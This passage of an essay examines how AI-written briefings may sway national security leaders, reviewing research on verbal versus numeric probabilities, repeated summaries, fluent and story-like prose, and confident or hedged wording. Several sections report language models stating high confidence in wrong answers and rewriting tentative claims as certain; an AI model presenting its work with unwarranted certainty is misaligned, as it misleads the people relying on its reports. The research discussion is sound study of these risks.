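| Almost certainly not | 7% | give or take about 5 |

An earlier draft of Kent's table had eleven phrases. He dropped it as falsely precise, because the evidence could not support distinctions that fine. One colleague still accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The margins seem a fair answer, since a reader who sees "75%, give or take 12" learns both the estimate and how rough it is, which is more than they would learn from "probable" or a bare 75%. But the table never became a standard part of the estimates, and David Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*,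 published by the CIA, found general agreement only on "probable" and some of its equivalents.

A model's paragraph that calls an attack "likely" has all these difficulties, and the leader cannot ask each author what they meant.

### Officials who read the odds as figures

Friedman and colleagues tested the illusions-of-rigor argument directly. They wrote short scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some participants read the chances in words, others as percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts judged it either "likely" or 65% likely that Islamic State was holding three aid workers in a particular compound. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the mission and for waiting for more information.

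People who saw percentages were no readier to act and no less inclined to wait, though they should have been if numbers create an illusion of rigor. Support for the rescue fell in every group that saw numbers. The participants included 407 students at two advanced military colleges, most of them serving US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel.

| Who took part | Change in support for the rescue with numbers | Change across all scenarios |
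|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | −0.92 (p = .03) | −0.10 (p = .49) |
| 199 officials, Air University | −0.81 (p < .001) | saw only the rescue |
| 1,458 online volunteers | −0.98 (p < .001) | −0.45 (p < .001) |

The rescue figures come from the version with middling odds, the only one that all three groups read. The effect there is large and steady, but it is much less general than the rescue alone suggests, because the War College officials showed no clear change across all the scenarios. At Air University, support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers, and the online volunteers moved in the same direction.

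One reason a percentage would make an officer more cautious may be that it can be used in arithmetic. The rescue depended on the hostages being there (65%) and on special forces getting them out alive if they were (80%), so the chance of success was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. A reader can work that out, or at least sense that it is not much better than even, but can't multiply "likely" by "very likely". Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that nobody teaches people to do sums with probability words.

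The numbers may also have led to more caution because they conveyed a higher risk than the words did. Friedman and colleagues turned "unlikely" into a 35% chance of killing or wounding civilians, the middle of an official range, but a review they cite puts the usual reading of "unlikely" at about 16%. Officers who read the word may have pictured less than half the risk, though participants who saw words also got a scale showing how the phrases ranked, which may have narrowed the gap. If this explains much of the result, the numbers helped by removing a misunderstanding, which is still useful to a leader, and not because numbers in themselves make people more careful. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from weighing the risks better or from a dislike of deciding by numbers, and they add that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right.

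The test may also have understated the illusion of rigor, because both versions told participants that the analysts stressed that their judgments were subjective and their information incomplete. A leader who sees only "0.35" gets no such warning.

Obama seems not to have needed the illusion when his advisers disagreed about whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. But he could question the people behind those figures, which a leader with a single machine score cannot do.

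Using numbers did make the people giving the assessments less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and another online sample for the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. They scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so an official who gave 90% to something false scored 0.81, and one who gave 70% scored 0.49. Lower scores were better. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases. Their answers were on average 26 points from an even chance, against 19 for the phrases, and they were wrong too often to justify the extra confidence. The difference in scores depends partly on how the phrases are converted into figures, and under another conversion it shrank to 6%. It disappeared among the more accurate half of the participants.

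So a leader could interpret "90%" sensibly and still go wrong, because the analyst should have written 75%. The problem seems correctable in people. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study with 1,894 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. A language model's stated probabilities may or may not err in the same way, though ChatGPT-5 often attached very high ones to wrong LSAT answers.

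Numbers don't reliably make an adviser more believable. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasters' credibility after the outcome was known. When forecasters had given an event a low chance, those who had used a number kept more credibility if it happened, and those who had used words kept more if it didn't. For events given a high chance, the format made no difference. The second experiment, which is more relevant to briefings, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. A leader told that an attack is "likely" may therefore hear a recommendation to act before the briefing makes one.

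### When two advisers agree

Leaders rarely hear only one forecast, and the format also affects how people combine several. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers each gave 60%, people usually stayed near 60%. When both said "likely", people more often concluded that the event was "very likely". They averaged the numbers but, in effect, treated the second verbal forecast as added evidence. The same pattern held below 50%, where two "unlikely" forecasts led people to lower their estimates further.

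Nobody has fully explained this. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that researchers tested several explanations and found strong support for none. It also says participants probably didn't think a second verbal forecast added more new information than a second numerical one. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, offers the plausible explanation that "likely" directs attention to the event happening, so a second "likely" reinforces the first, whereas a second "60%" seems merely to repeat it.

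Counting can be correct. Suppose that a leader starts at even odds, and that one agent's report is good enough to justify a 70% chance of attack, or odds of 7 to 3. A second agent with separate access sends an equally good report. The odds multiply:

> one report: 7/3, or 70%
>
> two independent reports: 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 84%

Now suppose there is only one agent. Two agencies give the agent's report to the same language model, and each receives a summary that calls an attack likely. The evidence still justifies 70%, but a leader who counts the summaries as two reports goes to 84%, which lowers the estimated chance of no attack from 30% to 16%. If both summaries had given "70%", a leader who averaged them would have correctly stayed at 70%. But averaging would leave the leader 14 points too low if there were two agents.

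Telling the leader where the summaries came from may be only a partial safeguard. In the first study in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024), 241 online participants heard identical forecasts from two tennis scouts and estimated a doubles team's chances after each one, on a nine-point scale. Sometimes each scout had watched a different player, and sometimes both had watched both players. The second forecast moved participants 0.38 points toward certainty when the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 points when they had the same evidence. Participants took the source into account but didn't fully discount the repetition.

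The format made a larger difference. Verbal forecasts moved participants 0.45 points toward certainty on average, and numeric ones moved them 0.15. Knowing that the scouts shared their evidence reduced the movement about equally in both formats, so verbal forecasts still moved participants more.

In a second study, with 238 participants, the scouts' forecasts differed slightly. Among forecasts above 50%, people who heard a stronger figure and then a weaker one, such as 80% followed by 70%, lowered their estimates by 0.16 points. People who heard "quite likely" followed by "rather likely" raised theirs by 0.20, even though the second forecast was weaker. In a briefing, a cautious second summary meant to calm a leader could have the opposite effect if it also leaned toward attack.

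These shifts are small, and they come from a tennis question put to Americans recruited online, with human scouts. Two people who watch the same match may notice different things, so their agreement adds a little information even when they share the evidence. Two summaries of one report by the same model add less, and the model can easily produce ten more. Readers who know this may still be swayed by the repetition, since the car-price participants took two matching verdicts from one model as confirmation, although they saw verdicts rather than probabilities. A direct test would give officers two model-written summaries, either of one report or of two, with the odds in words for some officers and in figures for others. It would check whether the second summary moves officers only when it describes a second report.

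## Why might fluent and coherent text persuade beyond its evidence?

Fluency and narrative coherence could each make the paragraph about the fuel trucks sway a leader more than its evidence justifies. *Fluency* is how easily people read and understand a text, whether or not it is true. *Narrative coherence* is how well the parts of an account fit together as one causal story. A text can have one without the other. For example, an agent might tell a perfectly coherent story in broken English, or list unrelated troop movements in smooth prose. The evidence for an effect of coherence is stronger. Making a text easier to read has a small and unreliable effect on belief, whereas putting the same facts in story order has changed verdicts in a mock murder trial.

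### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in strong blue or red, others in paler colours that were harder to read. Students judged the pale statements true about as often as chance would predict and the strongly coloured ones somewhat more often, although colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The usual explanation is that when a statement is easy to take in, people treat that ease as a sign that it is true. The effect was small, with a *d* of 0.13, meaning the two averages differed by about an eighth of the typical spread in answers.

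Besides colour, *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent as sources of ease. Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) concluded that fluency "exerts the same influence on judgments independently of how it is generated". If they were right, anything that made a briefing easier to take in would also make it more believable, and a language model's clear sentences would always have that advantage.

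Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, quote that conclusion and dispute it. They separated how easy a statement is to see from how easy its meaning is to grasp. In their first experiment, 264 online participants rated trivia statements shown in strong or weak contrast. Some statements paraphrased something the participants had read earlier. This repetition affected judgments of truth more than contrast did, while contrast had more effect on judgments of how attractive the statements looked. People seem to use the kind of ease that is relevant to the judgment they are making.

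Later work has further weakened the evidence that people are more likely to believe text that is visually easier to read. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When they pooled their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

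Wording is closer to what a language model changes, but a well-known effect of wording has also shrunk in replication. In 2010, 46 people rated trivia statements as more likely to be true when they were worded concretely ("The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson") than when they were worded abstractly ("The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens"). Both example sentences are false. The effect size was 0.48, on a scale similar to *d*. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019), repeated the experiment twice, each time with about five times as many people, and found effects of 0.08 in classrooms and 0.11 online. Neither was clearly different from zero.

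The effect of repetition has held up much better, averaging about 0.49 across 70 studies. A briefing office should therefore worry less about an attractive layout than about a claim that appears in the key judgments, a map caption and a chatbot's answer to a follow-up question. Rewording the claim each time would not remove the effect, since Vogel and colleagues' participants showed it when reading paraphrases. But all these experiments used trivia that few people knew and nobody had a reason to check, whereas a leader has more reason to doubt a claim about an attack.

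### Polish with the content held fixed

None of those experiments used text from a language model. A direct test would give experts the same machine analysis, with the same error, in either plain or polished prose and count how many caught the error. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes almost exactly this design, varying the fluency of an AI aid's output while keeping its analysis constant, including a logical error. The abstract lists expected contributions but no results, so the idea that eloquence stops experts from noticing errors is still a hypothesis.

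The most informative results so far come from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which compared paragraphs people wrote alone with paragraphs they wrote with AI help. In one study, 7,996 readers gave their position on an issue before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones. In another study, 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they entrusted 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI.

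These gains were larger when the AI had distorted the original more. With little distortion, readers entrusted only 0.58 pence more to the author, and the paragraph was not detectably more persuasive (p = .88). With heavy distortion, they entrusted 2.49 pence more, and the paragraph was 2.87 points more persuasive. This counts against the idea that smooth sentences persuade by themselves, because most of the advantage appeared where the AI had changed how the writer or the opinion came across. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because an AI that barely distorted a paragraph may also have done little to polish it.

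Polish and content are hard to separate in practice. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how a language model's rewriting affects the certainty of a scientific finding. Judges compared the original with a paraphrase or a version adapted for a journal, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that made the claim more confidently. An analyst who asks a model only to tidy a sentence could likewise find that "the trucks may indicate preparation" has become "the trucks indicate preparation".

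In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants rated research abstracts written by people, edited by a model or generated by a model. When participants knew how much a model had contributed, they reported trust of 0.83 above neutral for the edited abstracts, 0.78 for the human ones and 0.54 for the generated ones. When they had to guess, their trust was neutral. So the model's editing added little or no trust, and knowing where the text came from mattered more.

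Text written by language models is not always as fluent as people assume. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that the models' explanations were more complex and harder to read than human ones, and slightly less certain in tone. Newer models or better instructions might reverse that result.

Even the way text appears on a screen can affect trust a little. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people trusted AI writing tools more when the words appeared in normal order than when they appeared backwards or at random. Presentation style accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust. Some participants said that slow, word-by-word text seemed more human, as if someone were typing it. Chatbot answers often appear this way, while a score appears all at once.

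### The same evidence in story order

The evidence on coherence comes mainly from mock juries. A juror's task is fairly similar to an analyst's, since jurors hear testimony out of order and with gaps, often with no direct evidence of motive. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed the *story model*, in which jurors turn the evidence into a causal story, learn what each possible verdict requires and choose the verdict that best matches the story. In this model, jurors base their decision on their own summary rather than the raw evidence.

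To test it, they had 130 college students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side. Every student heard the same sentences. For some, a side's evidence came in *story order*, the order in which the events had happened. For others, it came in *witness order*, the order in which the witnesses had given it at the trial. The students then chose a verdict of murder or not guilty.

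| Share who chose "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

With the same facts, the conviction rate was 31% when the defence's evidence was easier to follow as a story and 78% when the prosecution's was. These figures are rough, since each condition had only about 30 students, and the prosecution always spoke first. Still, the effect is far larger than any in the research on colours and wording. Better memory doesn't seem to explain it, because Pennington and Hastie later found that jurors remembered the evidence equally well in either order.

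Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* defines a coherent story as complete, consistent and plausible. Jurors who judge by those qualities give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and to how strongly each piece of evidence supports the next conclusion. The fuel-truck paragraph has a cause, a motive, a deadline and a plan, so it reads as a coherent story. But it no longer shows that the motive comes from one agent.

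Readers also supply missing motives. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud while judging whether companies should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, and they often connected its parts with causes they had inferred. The motive they inferred most often was corporate greed. A reader of an assessment can likewise infer that an adversary is acting out of aggression, and doesn't need to infer it if a model has already written that motive into the text.

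A rival story does not always make people more careful. Pennington and Hastie's students were more confident when both sides came in story order. The researchers had not predicted this, because under the story model confidence should fall when two stories are both coherent and neither is the only explanation. Hastie also reports an experiment in which a weak defence story produced more guilty verdicts than no defence story. An assessment that gives the annual exercise one weak sentence as an "alternative explanation" might therefore make the attack explanation more persuasive.

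Experience may help people judge a coherent story more critically. Hastie and Pennington watched four judges work through two of the mock trials. The judges built stories too, but they spent much more time than the jurors on whether witnesses were credible and whether the inferences held. Four judges are too few to show much about judges in general, and they show even less about presidents.

### More detail, less probability

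A trial is about something that has already happened, while a leader usually wants to know what will happen next. For forecasts, there is a rule against which to check the pull of a good story. If A and B are two events, then:

> P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. Judging them more likely is the *conjunction fallacy*.

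For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. Both groups answered on a nine-step scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

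The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high guesses, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension (p < .01). Forecasters who read the longer scenario thus gave it more than three times the probability that the other group gave the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that an easier question influenced their answers, namely how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union did invade Poland. A break would be quite likely in that case, which would have raised their estimate for the two events together.

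Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, so the result doesn't depend on people comparing them and taking the shorter one to mean "a suspension without an invasion". A better objection is that the scenario may have reminded forecasters of a route to a suspension that they would otherwise have overlooked. In that case the longer story improved their estimates, and the group that saw only the suspension guessed too low. A similar question about oil gives this objection some support. Forecasters put a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic price rise at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman think this gap was smaller because anyone asked about oil consumption already thinks of prices.

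Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. A reminder cannot explain this error, because the students answered both questions. The error rate fell to 31% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% among those who were told about "100 participants" and gave counts instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11%.

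The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that using counts instead of probabilities can make biases like this one disappear. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The health-survey results support much of Gigerenzer's case, but counting is harder for a possible war because nobody can survey 100 similar crises.

Motives are an especially effective kind of added detail. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr. P., an importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and had them rank what the police might find by likelihood. Of the students who read that he "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. Of those who read that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The motive makes the claim narrower, since he might have killed for some other reason, but it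 also makes the killing easier to believe. The phrase "in response to last week's sanctions" does the same in the fuel-truck paragraph. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive usually has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and isn't the first thing a reader would think of.

Small doubts add up quickly in a longer account of escalation. If an assessment describes five steps, each 80% likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

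| Step in the story | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the whole story is true so far |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership believes that a strike on it is coming | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It decides to strike first | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| It orders two missile bases to prepare | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| It uses the annual exercise to hide the preparations | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| It launches within 72 hours | 0.80 | 0.33 |

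Each step is probable, but the story as a whole has only about a one-in-three chance of being true. For the whole to be 80% likely, each step would have to be about 96% likely. A reader who judges the paragraph by how convincing its typical sentence is will put the likelihood of the whole story near 80%.

The 0.33 is the probability of this particular story, and the probability of an attack is higher. The adversary might launch on the fourth day, or without using the exercise as cover. If the chance of an attack is 15% when the story is false, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.15, or about 43%. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that a single vivid scenario draws attention away from outcomes that can come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. A leader who spots a weak step in the story would be wrong to dismiss the danger for that reason alone.

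Smooth prose also makes evidence and guesses look the same. The photographs of the trucks are evidence, and a good reason to raise the estimate. The link to sanctions and the 72-hour deadline are guesses, and each one makes the story less likely to be true as written.

### What good writing used to show

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. It can produce correct grammar and clear order very easily. Coherence is almost as easy, because a cause or motive that fits the previous sentences is often a likely continuation, whether or not anyone has observed it. Many current systems can also search documents and check a draft against them, but their writing can be just as smooth when they haven't. If asked, a model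 can write an equally tidy paragraph for the opposite conclusion in seconds.

This changes what a reader can infer from good writing. Suppose that half of all drafts rest on careful work. Before language models, perhaps 80% of the careful drafts and 20% of the careless ones read well, because someone who wrote a clear account of the trucks had usually studied the reports. Of 100 drafts, 40 careful and 10 careless ones would then read well, so a well-written draft had an 80% chance of being careful. If a model now makes 95% of both kinds read well, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before the reader opened the document. These percentages are invented, but good writing stops being evidence of careful work whenever careless authors can produce it as easily as careful ones.

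Clumsy writing also becomes harder to interpret. One participant in *LLM or Human?* thought a machine had written a human's abstract because it was "not good academic writing". Official formatting is similarly hard to interpret, as the false report about the Chinese ship suggests.

Fluency and coherence still give readers some evidence about whether a claim is true. A claim that someone has heard from many separate sources feels familiar and is also more likely to be true than one heard from nobody. An account that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. Coherence can be strong evidence when the facts come from independent sources and would be hard to fit into a false story. If the intercepts, the photographs and the agent had each pointed to the same launch date, their agreement would be hard to dismiss.

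A writer who can choose which facts to include and invent the links between them can tell a coherent story for almost any conclusion. Calling the annual exercise "cover" was one such invented link. People do something similar when they weigh evidence themselves. Mock jurors who lean towards one verdict, for example, tend to reinterpret the remaining evidence until it agrees, which psychologists call a *coherence shift*. A leader who receives only the reinterpreted evidence can't see where the original evidence conflicted.

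Prose still has an advantage over a bare score because written reasons give readers something to criticize, as the self-contradicting explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A leader who reads the five-step story can ask how anyone knows about the 72 hours. But explanations also made participants in that experiment less inclined to ask follow-up questions.

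## What does a confident tone add?

The paragraph about the fuel trucks doesn't mark the adversary's motives as guesses, so a reader may assume that somebody has good evidence for them. With human advisers that is often a sensible inference, because people tend to sound surer when they know more. Psychologists call this inference from certainty to knowledge the *confidence heuristic*. It works only if advisers are right more often when they sound more certain. A language model can sound certain about almost anything, and experiments find that users overestimate how often its answers are right. Hedges reduce this error but don't remove it.

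### Why people trust advisers who sound sure

People with shared goals can pool what they know if speakers express as much confidence as their evidence supports and listeners follow whoever sounds surest. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) credit this idea to Thomas and McFadyen, who showed mathematically that it works. It depends on both sides wanting the same outcome. A customer has little reason to believe a used-car dealer who confidently promises five more years from a car, because the dealer profits from the sale even if the car breaks down.

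To test whether knowing more makes people more confident, and so more persuasive, the researchers put 56 students in pairs. Both partners looked at the same nine photographs and tried to identify a suspect. Each also had a police-style composite picture that the other could not see. One composite closely resembled the suspect, and the other did not look much like anyone. The students' pay depended on both partners' choices, so the student with the poor composite did best by noticing that the other knew more.

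Confidence was a useful clue to who was right. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a good composite chose the right face 73% of the time and were on average 71% confident when they did. Those with a poor composite chose the right face only 7% of the time and were about 38% confident in their wrong choices. When students could talk, the better-informed partner's confidence was persuasive. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces.

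A third experiment compared face-to-face conversation with instant messaging. Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to do better in person, where they could hear hesitation and see facial expressions, but the effect was similar in both. This suggests that written messages can convey enough confidence to persuade. The partner with the stronger evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and going first may itself have been persuasive. A leader who consults a model before anyone else hears the model's answer first, even when the evidence behind it is weak.

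In earlier studies that Pulford and colleagues review, listeners gave confident speakers the benefit of the doubt but revised their opinion if feedback showed that the confidence was unjustified. People choosing stocks preferred overconfident financial advisers, but feedback could make those advisers less persuasive. In a crisis, such feedback may never come. If a leader moves aircraft away from forward bases and no strike follows, nobody can be sure whether the warning was wrong or the move prevented the attack.

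A leader who knows an adviser's record still has to use it to interpret the adviser's confidence. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, an adviser who is about as accurate as the decision-maker should not gain influence merely by sounding surer on average. The decision-maker should rescale the adviser's confidence, so that "90%" counts for little from someone who says 90% about everything, but this requires seeing many of the adviser's judgments. *Own and others’ confidence in social information use* notes that, on complex issues, experts may be reluctant to express full confidence while people with a superficial understanding are convinced they are right. A leader could therefore favor a model's unqualified claim over an analyst's honestly hedged one.

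### What users think a model knows

The *calibration gap* is users' average belief that a model's answers are right, minus the share that are right. Suppose that an officer reads 20 model-written judgments and, on average, gives each an 80% chance of being right. Later, 12 of the 20 prove correct:

> calibration gap = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points

An officer with no gap could still use the model badly. Someone who gave every judgment a 60% chance would be right on average but would not know which 12 to act on.

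Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined both problems in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They defined the calibration gap slightly differently, comparing users' confidence with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. In their example, the model answers a multiple-choice question with C, to which it assigns a probability of 0.46. A user who reads the model's explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the correct answer is A. Chatbot users do not normally see the model's internal confidence.

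In the experiments, 301 online participants in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all models from 2024 or earlier. The questions covered exam subjects and trivia, and most participants probably didn't know the answers. They used only the model's explanation to estimate the chance that each answer was right. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy.

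Another group read explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. An analyst who asks a model to expand two sentences into a page could therefore make a judgment seem better founded without adding any evidence.

Both problems shrank when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with doubtful language for low probabilities and firm language for high ones. Users' estimates moved closer to the model's probabilities, and users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At least for these questions, the model's probabilities contained useful information about its reliability that its usual prose did not convey.

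The overestimation may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence, which probably included more hard cases than a random selection would. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Judgments about a rival leader's intentions may be at least as hard, but participants in these experiments didn't read any judgments of that kind.

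### What happens when a model hedges

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges change what people do as well as what they believe. They gave 404 US adults, recruited online, eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in 2023.

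One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one. A fourth group had no AI system, and everyone could search the internet.

| Group | Gave the system's answer | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong | Correct overall |
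|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy, and both changes were statistically significant. General hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests that first-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones.

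People still relied too much on the system. Those in the first-person group followed about 52% of the system's wrong answers, while people without the system got only 35% of the same questions wrong. People without the system also did slightly better overall than any group that had it, as might be expected since it was right half the time.

When the system expressed doubt in the first person about some answers, it may also have made people warier of its other answers. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the group shown first-person hedges were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge and 32.8% in the group shown general hedges. Kim, Liao and colleagues did not test this comparison.

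Hedges also seem to work partly by prompting people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group searched the internet on 34% of questions with hedged answers and 23% of those with unhedged ones. People without the AI system searched on 93% of questions. A hedge might help less if a leader has no time to search. It might just leave the leader unsure, which is still better than being sure of something false.

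First-person hedges helped people answer more questions correctly, but people who saw them were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges). One participant in that group called the system "very non-committal" and could not trust it.

### Confident wording in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how often models sound certain when they are wrong, and whether people rely on them when they do. They gave the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin to GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all from 2024. They prompted the models to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer.

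GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded with near-absolute certainty. In English, it was wrong in 11% of these answers and 19% of all answers, so its confident wording was some indication of accuracy. The larger Llama model was wrong in 36% of its most confident English answers and 33% of all its English answers, so its confident wording was not a useful indication of accuracy.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and tested everyone in English too. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

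| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confidently worded answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product of the two rates | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row estimates how often a confidently worded answer would be both wrong and followed. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different questions. Participants also never saw a complete answer, so they could not notice if one was absurd. Reliance in this test means deciding not to check, which is still an important decision for anyone reading a briefing.

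The Japanese results suggest that counting hedges is not enough to predict how much people will rely on an answer. Most of GPT-4o's expressions in Japanese were weak, as is usual in Japanese writing. But the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, probably because they read some hedges as ordinary politeness. A hedge could similarly lose some of its force when an ally translates a briefing, or when a model adds it to every sentence.

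People tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on those with words like "definitely". Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express their confidence unless asked. So a model can sound certain without boastful language, just by leaving out expressions of doubt. "The leadership fears that it will be hit first" is an example of such a plain statement.

### Does a model's stated confidence mean anything?

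A leader or briefer could ask the model directly how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a fictional user or reply "I don't know". The models had not been told about this step when they gave their ratings.

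One way to judge such ratings is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher rating. Useless ratings would score 50% and perfect ones 100%. For four models that answered without reasoning at length first, the stated ratings scored between 51% and 68%, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 62% and 80%. Across all eight models, the stated ratings predicted whether the model would later submit the answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 16 points on average.

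That gap could arise even if stated confidence were only an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some cut-off, the rating will predict the withholding almost perfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could account for. In the four models without long reasoning, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would submit, with a typical score of 64%, but it had no consistent relation to which answers were right (49%). Stated confidence therefore seems to include something besides evidence about accuracy, although the test depends on how well the internal probabilities capture that evidence.

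The ratings were somewhat informative. In every test, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. For *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the internal probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. A briefer who asks a model how sure it is and gets "90%" learns mostly that the model would put the answer forward, and can't conclude that nine in ten such answers are right.

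Reasoning models raise another problem, because readers may take visible hesitation as a sign of careful thought. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive each step sounded with how confident the model was internally, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

> faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness of the wording − internal confidence|

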